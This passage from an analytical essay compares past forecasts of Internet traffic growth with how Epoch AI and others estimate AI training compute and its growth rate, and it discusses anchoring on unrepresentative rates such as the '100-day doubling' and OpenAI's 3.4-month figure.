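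Other objections were that Roberts's figures conflicted with each other and with carriers' revenue. In 2001 he said traffic had grown by a factor of 2.8 a year before 2000, but in January 2000 he had written that fourfold annual growth began in 1998. One of his slides showed traffic rising from 20 bits per second in 1970 to 300 million in 1995, which is a factor of 1.94 a year. He also estimated that prices were halving every year. If traffic was quadrupling, carriers' revenue should have been doubling, but their Internet revenue from businesses was growing by 30 to 50 percent.

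Odlyzko acknowledged that traffic could still be growing as fast as Roberts claimed, since the Internet used only a small part of the fiber in the ground. He expected the carriers' revenues to show whether Roberts was right within a year or two. No revenue boom came, and many of the carriers went bankrupt. According to Caslon Analytics, Roberts had also expected fourfold annual growth to last through 2008. From the low end of the range for December 2000, that growth would have brought US backbone traffic to about 1,300 exabytes a month by the end of 2008 (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Cisco's *The History and Future of Internet Traffic* puts world traffic in 2014 at 42.4 exabytes a month.

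### Checking the London exchange against its own figures

Keith Mitchell's March 2000 claim about LINX, the London exchange, is easier to test. Odlyzko calculated from statistics on a LINX website that traffic had doubled about every 230 days in the year before the claim, but added that the actual doubling time was about 180 days. Roland Perry later recalled that LINX traffic had been tripling annually, which is equivalent to doubling about every 230 days.

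The exchange's old press releases provide a separate check. Jeremy Orbell of LINX looked them up in 2010 for a NANOG discussion that Andrew Odlyzko had started. The releases announced a peak of 200 megabits per second on April 27, 1998, and a peak of 2,000 on March 27, 2000. That tenfold increase in 700 days is equivalent to doubling every 211 days. The peak reached 5,000 megabits per second in January 2001, which gives a doubling time of 219 days from March 2000.

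One pair of press releases does support Mitchell. LINX announced 850 megabits on August 24, 1999 and 1,000 on September 17, and growth at that pace doubles traffic in 102 days. But the interval is only 24 days and falls at the end of the summer holidays, when traffic would probably pick up anyway.

The September release also claimed an increase of 455 percent, from 180 megabits "one year ago". Orbell noticed that LINX had already announced 200 megabits in April 1998, so the 180-megabit figure was probably about a year and a half old, and dating it to one year earlier made growth look much faster than it was.

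Even the true growth rate at LINX is a poor guide to traffic growth in general, because the number of member networks grew by about two thirds between March 1999 and March 2000. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that traffic per member rose by only about 120 percent, which is within their range for "doubling each year".

### A "Moore's Law" for data traffic

In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko proposed that data traffic naturally doubles each year, a law similar to Moore's. Gordon Moore had predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year for a decade, and versions of his rule have held for much longer. Coffman and Odlyzko had found that traffic about doubled each year even at institutions with plenty of spare capacity, and that large upgrades, such as those on the Swiss academic network's transatlantic link, hardly changed its growth rate. They concluded that the speed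 at which people adopt new applications limits traffic growth.

They expected the rate to last for the rest of the decade, mainly because there was so much stored data that could be sent. The world's hard disks held far more than the backbones could carry in a year, and disk capacity was also doubling every year. They also expected file-sharing programs such as Napster to turn home computers into sources of traffic. They admitted their law was fragile, since a single workstation could in principle fill a university's link. But they thought it safest to assume that it would hold, because betting against such laws in other fields had been "a loser's game".

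There were already signs that growth was slowing. At various companies, data traffic growth was falling toward a doubling every 18 or 24 months. Growth at Waterloo had dropped to about 55 percent, partly because the university had limited its users. Some analysts forecast that traffic on the whole Internet would be growing around 50 percent a year by about 2005. Coffman and Odlyzko mentioned this forecast but did not adopt it.

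The analysts turned out to be right. US backbones carried about 100,000 terabytes a month in October 2002, by Odlyzko's estimate, and in a 2003 paper he still described annual growth as close to doubling. But he estimated US traffic at the end of 2006 at about 2 gigabytes a month per person, or about 600,000 terabytes for 300 million people. Traffic had therefore grown by an average of about 53 percent a year since late 2002. The per-person figure is rounded, but even 2.5 gigabytes would mean growth of only 62 percent a year, below the 70 percent that counted as doubling. Growth therefore fell below that threshold at some point between 2003 and 2006. By 2008 Odlyzko put most annual growth rates in the United States and the world at 50 to 60 percent.

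If traffic had doubled every year from the December 2000 estimate, it would have reached 1.3 to 2.2 million terabytes a month by the end of 2006. That forecast was two to four times too high after six years. A forecast based on the 100-day claim would have been more than 100,000 times too high over the same period. Both forecasts are flawed because they assume a constant growth rate, but compounding a lower rate produces a much smaller error.

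A factor of two to four still mattered to the carriers. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic grows 50 percent in a year while the cost of carrying each unit falls by a third, total cost hardly changes. The industry could therefore handle that growth without spending more, and suppliers had to wait longer for traffic to absorb the glut.

The slowdown was uneven. In Hong Kong, where traffic per person was about six times the US level, yearly growth fell from 122 percent in early 2005 to 11 percent in early 2008. Meanwhile, ESnet's traffic more than doubled in each of the two years to June 2007.

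Odlyzko (2017), in *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic*, wrote that actual trends had "falsified this conjecture". By then, traffic in industrialized countries was growing 20 to 30 percent a year. The large reserves of data he and Coffman had pointed to still existed, but most of that data had never moved onto the network, and he was unsure why. Nearly half the world's people were already online, so the number of users could not keep growing fast, and many users were switching to phones, which had small screens, weak batteries and data caps. Wireless traffic also grew rapidly for a while after smartphones arrived. In the United States, it more than doubled from 2012 to 2013, then grew 26 percent the next year.

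### The "exaflood" and later forecasts

Warnings of a flood of Internet traffic became more common while growth was slowing. Bret Swanson of the Discovery Institute, a think tank, published "The Coming Exaflood" in the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2007. Technology Liberation Front's *Bret Swanson on Net Neutrality* (2007) quotes his argument that new regulation would kill the investment needed to carry the coming video traffic. In November 2007 the research firm Nemertes warned that demand could exceed capacity by 2010 and estimated that preventing this would take $137 billion of investment worldwide, according to Government Technology's *User Demand for the Internet Could Outpace Network Capacity by 2010*. iTnews' *Internet could face meltdown by 2010* quotes Nemertes' finding that core fiber would cope with "virtually any conceivable user demand" and that the bottleneck would be the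 links to homes and offices. A year later Nemertes moved the date to 2012 because of the economic crisis, according to De Maesschalck (2008), in *Internet risks running out of bandwidth by 2012*.

Forecasters in 2008 disagreed even about how fast traffic was already growing. CircleID's *How Fast is Internet Traffic Growing?* (2008) compared Odlyzko's estimate of 50 to 60 percent a year with Nemertes's 50 to 100 percent, and objected that Odlyzko saw only public data while traffic was increasingly moving to private connections. The objection was fair and had applied to his work since 1998. But Cisco, which makes network equipment and had its own sources, later estimated a similar rate. Satellite Markets' *Annual Global IP Traffic Will Reach the Zettabyte Threshold* (2011) gives Cisco's estimate that world traffic had grown eightfold in five years, or about 52 percent a year.

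The forecasts were even further apart. For the five years from 2007, the chief technology officer of the carrier Qwest predicted growth of 18.5 percent a year, while Nemertes predicted about 100 percent. Over five years, traffic would grow 2.3-fold at the first rate and 32-fold at the second. Swanson and George Gilder chose about 55 percent. In January 2008 they estimated that US traffic could reach a zettabyte (1,000 exabytes) a year by 2015, according to No Jitter's *The Coming Exaflood*.

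Cisco published a new forecast every year, so its record is easier to follow. Cisco (2008) expected world traffic to grow sixfold from 2007 to 2012. Cisco (2009) cut the total for 2012 from 522 to 510 exabytes and made its first forecast for 2013. The outcomes below for 2013 and 2015 come from Cisco's later estimates. The 2015 figure, about 72 exabytes a month, follows from the growth rate in *The Zettabyte Era* (2016). The 2013 figure, 7 gigabytes a month per person, comes from an earlier edition.

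| Forecast | Yearly growth assumed | Predicted traffic | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001 | 100% | US, end of 2006: 1.3–2.2 exabytes a month | about 0.6 |
| Swanson and Gilder, 2008 | about 55% | US, 2015: about 83 exabytes a month | about 72 for the whole world |
| Cisco, 2009 | 40% | World, 2013: 56 exabytes a month | about 50 |
| Cisco, 2011 | 32% | World, 2015: 80.5 exabytes a month | about 72 |

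Swanson and Gilder's growth rate described 2008 well, but their forecast still failed because they held that rate constant for years in which growth was falling and started from a high base. Their fiftyfold increase to one zettabyte implies about 20 exabytes for 2006, while Odlyzko's figure for US Internet traffic comes to about 7 exabytes. Part of the difference is probably due to definitions, because "IP traffic" usually includes private networks and television services that use the Internet's technology.

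Cisco's forecasts for four or five years ahead were only about 12 percent too high. Cisco judged them against its own estimates, not independent measurements, so the true error could be larger. Its forecasters assumed that growth would slow. They lowered their assumed annual growth rate from 40 percent in the 2009 forecast to 32 percent in the 2011 forecast and 22 percent in the 2016 forecast, which predicted 194 exabytes a month for 2020. If they had extended the 52 percent annual growth of 2005 to 2010 for another five years, they would have predicted about 160 exabytes a month for 2015, more than twice the later estimate for that year.

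## How AI training compute is estimated, and how fast it has grown

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The estimate is based on a list of models with a FLOP count for each, but developers report few of those counts. *Estimation*, a page of Epoch AI's database documentation, describes two main ways to estimate the missing counts. One uses the size of the model and its training data, and the other uses the chips and how long they ran.

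### Estimating from parameters and data

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter costs about 2 FLOP per token, for one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

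training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of large models has the same figure.

The estimate for Llama is fairly reliable because Meta published both numbers, but the rule is still approximate. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts the operations in the original 2017 Transformer layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. That model had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10^18. This is 38 percent too high because about 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables, which need no arithmetic. Without them, the rule comes within 3 percent of the detailed count. The error can be much larger for a mixture-of-experts model,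 which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The rule then needs the number of active parameters, but a developer may publish only the total.

### Estimating from chips and running time

If the developer describes the hardware instead, the calculation is

training compute = chips × running time × peak speed × utilization.

Utilization here is the average share of their peak speed that the chips reach during the run. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

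OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, a version of its picture-generating model ImageGPT from 2020, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. OpenAI did not give the utilization, so Epoch AI assumed 30 percent:

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

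The estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 at 50 percent utilization, the top of the usual range for large runs, and 6.8 × 10^21 at 25 percent, the reported value for GPT-3. The choice of utilization changes the result by up to a factor of two. The number format can matter more, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers for ImageGPT because a large company was likely to use them. It thought that not knowing such details could make its estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, wrong by a factor of four.

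### When developers publish neither

For some models, Epoch AI has to infer training compute from test scores. Models with more training compute tend to score higher, so Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute for each test, using models whose compute it knows. It then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model being estimated and takes the median across tests. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

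This method assumes that the new model gets about as much from each FLOP as the models used to fit the curve. If its developer has found better algorithms, the estimate will be too high. For that reason, Epoch AI did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models to which it did apply the method. Epoch AI also excludes these estimates from studies of how test scores depend on compute, since including them would be circular.

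The estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's training compute comes from secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI labels its records "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that it is 90 percent sure the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, which implies a range from about twice GPT-3's training compute to more than that of any known model. Both ends are hard to believe, so the label is more useful as a warning that the estimate is uncertain than as a measure of how uncertain it is.

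Estimates this rough are common for the largest models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, but it rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. For eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no number, only reasons to think they were above the threshold.

### Epoch AI's database and the growth rate

The database contained 3,545 models in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. A model counts as notable if it meets any of several criteria, such as more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best result on a recognized test, or historical importance. A model also qualifies if its training cost reaches $1 million or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Selecting models by training cost is close to selecting them by training compute,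 which is what the trend measures, so notable models are a poor guide to AI models in general.

Epoch AI defines frontier models as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. Its current estimate of fivefold growth is based on the top five language models.

Epoch AI estimates the growth rate by plotting the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fitting a straight line. A quantity that grows by a constant factor each year forms a straight line on such a plot. The current slope is 0.7 powers of ten a year, which means that compute grows about fivefold annually, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Coffman and Odlyzko's range for Internet traffic, 70 to 150 percent growth a year, is about as wide in proportion, since it corresponds to factors of 1.7 to 2.5. Over five years, training compute would grow about 1,000-fold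 at the lower end of Epoch AI's interval and nearly 7,800-fold at the upper end.

Errors in compute estimates distort the growth rate only if they change over time. If every estimate were twice the true value, the calculated growth rate would be the same. Similarly, a carrier's traffic can be used to estimate overall traffic growth without knowing the carrier's market share, as long as that share stays constant. But if the compute estimates were right in 2020 and three times too high in 2026, comparing the two years would give fivefold annual growth when the true rate was about 4.2-fold.

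Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, so the compute used in the largest known run grew about 4.3-fold a year between the two. Epoch AI estimates that about 40 percent of the growth in training compute among the top ten models since 2018 has come from using more chips. Longer runs and faster chips account for most of the rest.

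### How the estimate has changed since 2022

The database began in 2022 with Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, which included training compute estimates for 98 notable models released since 2010. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* repeated the analysis with 333 models. The 2025 figure below comes from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

| Published | Models | Period | Growth factor per year | Interval |
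|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Notable | 2010–2022 | 4.4 | 3.8–5.3 |
| 2022 | Large-scale | 2016–2022 | 2.3 | 1.6–3.0 |
| 2024 | Notable | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 |
| 2024 | Top ten of all kinds | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| 2024 | Top ten language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 |
| 2025 | Notable | since 2010 | 4.4 | not given |
| 2026 | Top five language models | since 2020 | 5 | 4–6 |

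The 4.4 of 2022 and the 5 of 2026 describe different groups of models, so the difference between them doesn't show that growth sped up. Within each group the estimates have hardly changed, except for the largest models, whose estimated rate rose from 2.3 in the 2022 analysis to 4.2 in the 2024 one.

Part of that change came from a new definition. In 2022 a model counted as large-scale if its training compute was far above the average for its time. When Epoch AI applied that definition to its 2024 data, it found growth of 3.7 times a year since 2010, compared with 5.3 for the top ten. Epoch AI also left out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the annual rate since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3. Leaving them out is defensible, but it raises the growth projected over five years by a factor of more than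 three.

In the 2024 analysis, Epoch AI recommended a growth rate of four- to fivefold a year. It tested this rate by starting from GPT-3 and projecting the training compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and both projections were close to its estimates. This was a weak test, because the data behind the recommended rate included those two models. With only the data from before GPT-3, plausible growth rates ranged from 3.2- to 6.9-fold a year, and the highest rate would have projected nearly nine times as much compute for GPT-4 as the lowest.

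Grok 4 is a better test because it came out more than a year after the data ended. Starting from GPT-3, fourfold growth a year gives 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, and fivefold growth gives 1.1 × 10^27. The estimate for Grok 4 falls between these figures, so the extrapolation was far more accurate than any forecast based on the 100-day claim.

### Fewer disclosures

According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), many leading companies stopped disclosing in 2024 how much compute they use for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure, but public information has become sparse. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked 62 selected systems. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had an estimate of training compute. Of the 27 closed systems,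 19 had no estimate, including all those from 2026. The sample covers only some systems, but the missing estimates are not random, because closed models include many of the largest.

Developers of open models also report their compute poorly. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation of 41 open releases and found that only two fully reported the compute of the final training run. Some gave chip-hours without clearly explaining which stage of training they covered. But 37 of the 41 reported the size of the training data, which together with the number of parameters is enough for a rough count of operations. This is why Costa could find an estimate for every open model.

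Developers of closed models often keep even the number of parameters secret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* lists Google, OpenAI and xAI among six companies that scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average company's transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. New indicators and newly included companies may explain some of that fall.

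Larger runs than Grok 4's have probably taken place. A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud at about 10^27 FLOP or somewhat more. It assumes that a company ran 300 megawatts of chips for three months at 40 percent utilization, which gives 1.3 × 10^27. Using 600 megawatts would double the result. Another forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also gives 1.3 × 10^27 for what is "probably Mythos 5", but the figures may match only because both posts use the same calculation. If the figure is right for a run around the start of 2026, it fits growth of about 4.5-fold a year since GPT-3. However, it is inferred from what a company could have done, so it doesn't confirm that a run of this size took place.

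### What training compute covers

Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stages that make a model more useful. Around September 2024, companies began using much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces what works. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods can achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

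OpenAI therefore had a reason to build a better model with less compute. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and training data, and its competitors were already ahead in coding. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary and thought that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

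Training compute can therefore grow at very different rates for the largest models and the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold yearly growth would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period. Some models used much more compute, but they were not always better than models trained with less.

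OpenAI's overall spending on research and development compute was still on course to rise, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Training compute counts only the final run that produces a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the figures were about 12 and 23 percent. The rest pays for experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. If a large model writes the data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to write that data.

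Compute for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate than compute for pretraining. Much of it goes to generating attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token instead of 6, and outsiders seldom know how many attempts there were. The chips also run less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. According to its documentation, Epoch AI records compute for fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, in a separate column, so the main figure could leave out some reinforcement learning on an existing base model.

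The unit has a similar problem to O'Dell's route-miles. Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, but an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. A company that switches to 8-bit training can therefore roughly double its estimated training compute with the same chips, running time and utilization, although the less precise operations may be worth less.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when people use it. Reasoning models give better answers if they work on a problem for longer, so a model's answers can improve without any change in its training compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users but pays the cost of inference again for each task.

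### How the evidence compares with the traffic record

In some ways training compute is much better documented than Internet traffic was after 1994. Anyone can recalculate the figure for Llama 3.1 from what Meta published, and Epoch AI's database includes notes on how it reached each estimate. Epoch AI also estimates each model's compute separately and derives the growth rate from those estimates. The later totals in the traffic table seem to come from applying a growth rate to an earlier estimate, so they cannot confirm that rate.

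Spending and chip sales provide further checks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers have. These figures limit how large a model's training run could have been, though they don't show how much compute it actually used. Coffman and Odlyzko could set a similar limit on traffic only where they knew a network's capacity.

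For the newest closed models, however, the evidence is no better than it was for the commercial backbones. Estimates depend on leaks, remarks by executives and assumptions about private equipment. They also come largely from one organization, Epoch AI, whereas traffic growth had rival estimates from Odlyzko and Roberts. Researchers who study training compute often start from Epoch AI's values, as Costa did, so an error in the database can pass into their work unnoticed.

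In both cases, data also became scarce during a period of change. The National Science Foundation's traffic statistics ended during the spurt of 1995 and 1996, and many AI companies stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024, when reinforcement learning began to change how they trained their models. The estimate of fivefold growth is therefore much better supported for 2020 to 2024 than for the years since, which matter most for extrapolation.

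## Anchoring on an unrepresentative growth rate

Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates that stay too close to a starting number. In a classic 1974 demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, spun it in front of their subjects, and asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the numbers were shown in rising order and 2,250 when they were shown in falling order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward by far too little.

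A forecaster can arrive at a wrong growth rate without anchoring. A trend fitted to a short or selected window can give a wrong rate even if the arithmetic is perfect, and anyone else using the same data would get the same result. A rate based on stale data may have been correct for a period that has since ended. A longer record can fix the first problem and newer figures the second, but a forecaster who is anchoring can have both and still not move far enough from the old number. Anchoring is the hardest of these faults to prove because outsiders usually see only the final forecast.

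### Too low in 1990, too high after 1996

Around 1990, according to Coffman and Odlyzko, telephone carriers and most of their suppliers expected traffic to keep growing at roughly the historical rate for voice calls, about 10 percent a year. These companies argued that they would not need wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends separate channels through one fiber on different colors of light, and thought that 10 gigabits per second would be enough for any channel. Even around 1995, the conventional wisdom was that eight channels per fiber would be plenty for the foreseeable future.

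The 10 percent figure was a good measurement. Coffman and Odlyzko give the average growth of interstate calling in the 1980s as 10.3 percent a year. A shorter period would have been a worse guide, since growth was 23 percent in 1984 and about 4 percent a year in the early 1990s. The carriers were wrong because a different kind of traffic was about to dominate their networks.

Coffman and Odlyzko's figures show how growth in total traffic can speed up even when growth in each part does not. At the end of 1997, US long-distance voice traffic was about 40,000 terabytes a month and growing 8 percent a year, while Internet traffic was about 3,000 terabytes a month and growing 100 percent a year. Together they were growing about 14 percent a year. By the end of 2000, voice had reached 53,000 terabytes a month and the Internet 20,000 to 35,000. At the same two growth rates, the total would then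 grow 33 to 45 percent a year, because the Internet made up more of it. These totals leave out private lines, which were also growing faster than voice. In 1990 the Internet backbone carried only one terabyte a month, too little for its growth to show in the total.

The carriers also had reason to distrust predictions of rapid growth, because earlier ones had failed. From the 1960s on, the industry had tried to sell video telephones, which were supposed to help fill its networks, but customers did not want them. The low forecast of 1990 may therefore have been partly a reasonable response to failed predictions, even though it looks like anchoring on a familiar number. In the early 1990s, companies lost a lot of money on the "telecommunications superhighway" and on plans to bring 500 television channels to every home, which may help explain why expectations were still low around 1995.

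Earlier forecasters had avoided extrapolating a short period of rapid growth. Between 1965 and 1970, the number of modems in the United States grew about 60 percent a year, to more than 150,000. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that this rate would have produced about 200 billion modems by the end of 2000. But projections made around 1970 assumed growth of 25 to 30 percent a year, which matched actual growth in the 1970s. Growth of about 30 percent seems to have continued through most of the 1990s. Thirty years of growth at 25 to 30 percent would give a believable 120 to 390 million modems.

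After 1996, the industry planned on the growth rate of the two-year spurt in Internet traffic. The spurt was short, and its growth rate was soon out of date. In April 1998, the Commerce Department published the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Applying that rate from December 1996, when Inktomi's data ended, would have overestimated April 1998 traffic more than elevenfold.

The 2001 CIBC report is the best candidate for anchoring in the psychologists' sense, because it repeated the 100-day claim even though its own exhibits contradicted it. But CIBC may never have compared the two rates, or may have chosen the higher one because it suited its interests. There is much stronger evidence that the industry used a short window and old data.

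### OpenAI's 3.4 months

In AI, the closest match to the 100-day claim comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is a doubling about every 103 days, or about 11.5-fold a year.

The chart behind this figure has 15 labeled results, from 2012 systems such as AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two DeepMind game-playing programs from late 2017. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, a small error next to the 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

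The choice of systems matters more. The chart includes DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, although OpenAI estimates that it used less than 1/200 of AlexNet's compute. A very low point early in the window makes the fitted line steeper, and so does a very high point near the end, such as AlphaGo Zero.

OpenAI later added results going back to 1959. From then until 2012, training compute doubled about every two years. The 3.4-month doubling time therefore covered five years in a record of almost sixty. OpenAI treated those five years as a "modern era" with its own trend, and thought it hard to be confident that the rapid growth would stop. But it also said that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, and that cost would eventually limit it. It suggested that the trend might continue for "several more years", and did not extrapolate it to the present.

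Others soon quoted different figures for the rate. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, gave the doubling time as 3.5 months and examined how long such growth could last. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, rounded it to three months. He also reported that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" (artificial general intelligence) was plausible. Garfinkel thought the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. The rounding makes a large difference over nine years, since compute would grow by a factor of 1.9 billion with a 3.5-month doubling time and 69 billion with a three-month one.

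The table extrapolates several growth rates for nine years from AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on OpenAI's figures.

| Assumed growth | Factor per year | Factor after nine years | Largest training run in late 2026, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 11.5 | 3.6 billion | 5.5 × 10^32 |
| Fivefold a year | 5 | 2.0 million | 2.9 × 10^29 |
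| Actual pace from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 | 2.85 | 12,000 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| Doubling every two years | 1.4 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^24 |

The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 3,300 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. This ratio is approximate because OpenAI and Epoch AI estimate compute somewhat differently. Some forum users calculate that the largest runs of early 2026 used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Even if that figure is right, extrapolating the 3.4-month doubling would give a result about 400,000 times too high.

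Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero at fivefold a year also overshoots, by a factor of more than 200. That rate fairly describes compute growth in the largest language models since 2020, but AlphaGo Zero is a bad starting point because its compute was so far above the trend that other developers took years to pass it. *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 forum post, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. The trend had ended around when OpenAI published it. A forecaster therefore needs a representative starting level as well as a representative rate.

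Epoch AI also found that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, and tentatively suggests why. Early experiments used little of the computing power that already existed, so once researchers learned that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly by using more of it. Training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, so growth slowed. This fits OpenAI's account, in which most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight chips, while large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Similarly, Internet traffic could multiply quickly during its spurt because it was still small enough to run on the existing telephone infrastructure.

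### Old rates in new articles

The 100-day doubling still appeared in print after it had stopped matching the data. In *Intelligent Computing*, a survey of the field, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2022) wrote that the computing power required for AI was doubling every 100 days and would grow more than a million times in five years. They cited no source, and the two figures do not agree. Computing power that doubles every 100 days grows about 312,000 times in five years, and to grow a million times it would have to double every 92 days.

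In *How to manage AI's energy demand*, a World Economic Forum article, Ammanath (2024) repeated the 100-day doubling time and wrote in the same paragraph that the energy needed for AI tasks was growing 26 to 36 percent a year. If both rates described the same work, computation per unit of energy would have to grow nine- or tenfold every year. Three months later, Kemene, Valkhof and Greene-Dewasmes (2024) used the same doubling time in *AI and energy*, also for the World Economic Forum. A later update to that article added mentions of the Chinese company DeepSeek and ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users but kept the doubling time.

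These claims probably come from OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time. If so, the figure was five to seven years out of date, while Inktomi's data were only about sixteen months old when the Commerce Department used them. OpenAI also measured something different, the compute used in the largest training runs, while the later articles describe the computing power that AI as a whole needs. Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute stock tripled in 2025, whereas doubling every 100 days would have multiplied it by 12.6.

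### The surge in chip sales in 2023

AI chip sales also had a spurt. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sales figures in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* add up to about 91,000 H100-equivalents for Nvidia and Google chips in the last quarter of 2022 and about 534,000 a year later. Nvidia's H100, which was new at the time, accounts for 88 percent of the increase.

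Anyone who extrapolated 2023's growth rate for another three years would have predicted a 216-fold increase in quarterly sales by the end of 2026. At 2.5-fold growth a year, sales would increase about 16-fold, so the prediction would be nearly 14 times too high.

The surge also affects longer fits. In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to sales since 2022 and got growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI published the 2.5-fold figure, which covers only the period since 2024 and lies outside that interval. Both calculations could be right, because the interval reflects only how far the data scatter around the line within the chosen window, not whether the window was well chosen. Over five years, the 3.3-fold rate gives four times as much growth as the 2.5-fold rate.

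Epoch AI's *NVIDIA chip production* found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total grows at that rate too, so this estimate suggests that 2.5 is closer to normal than 6.

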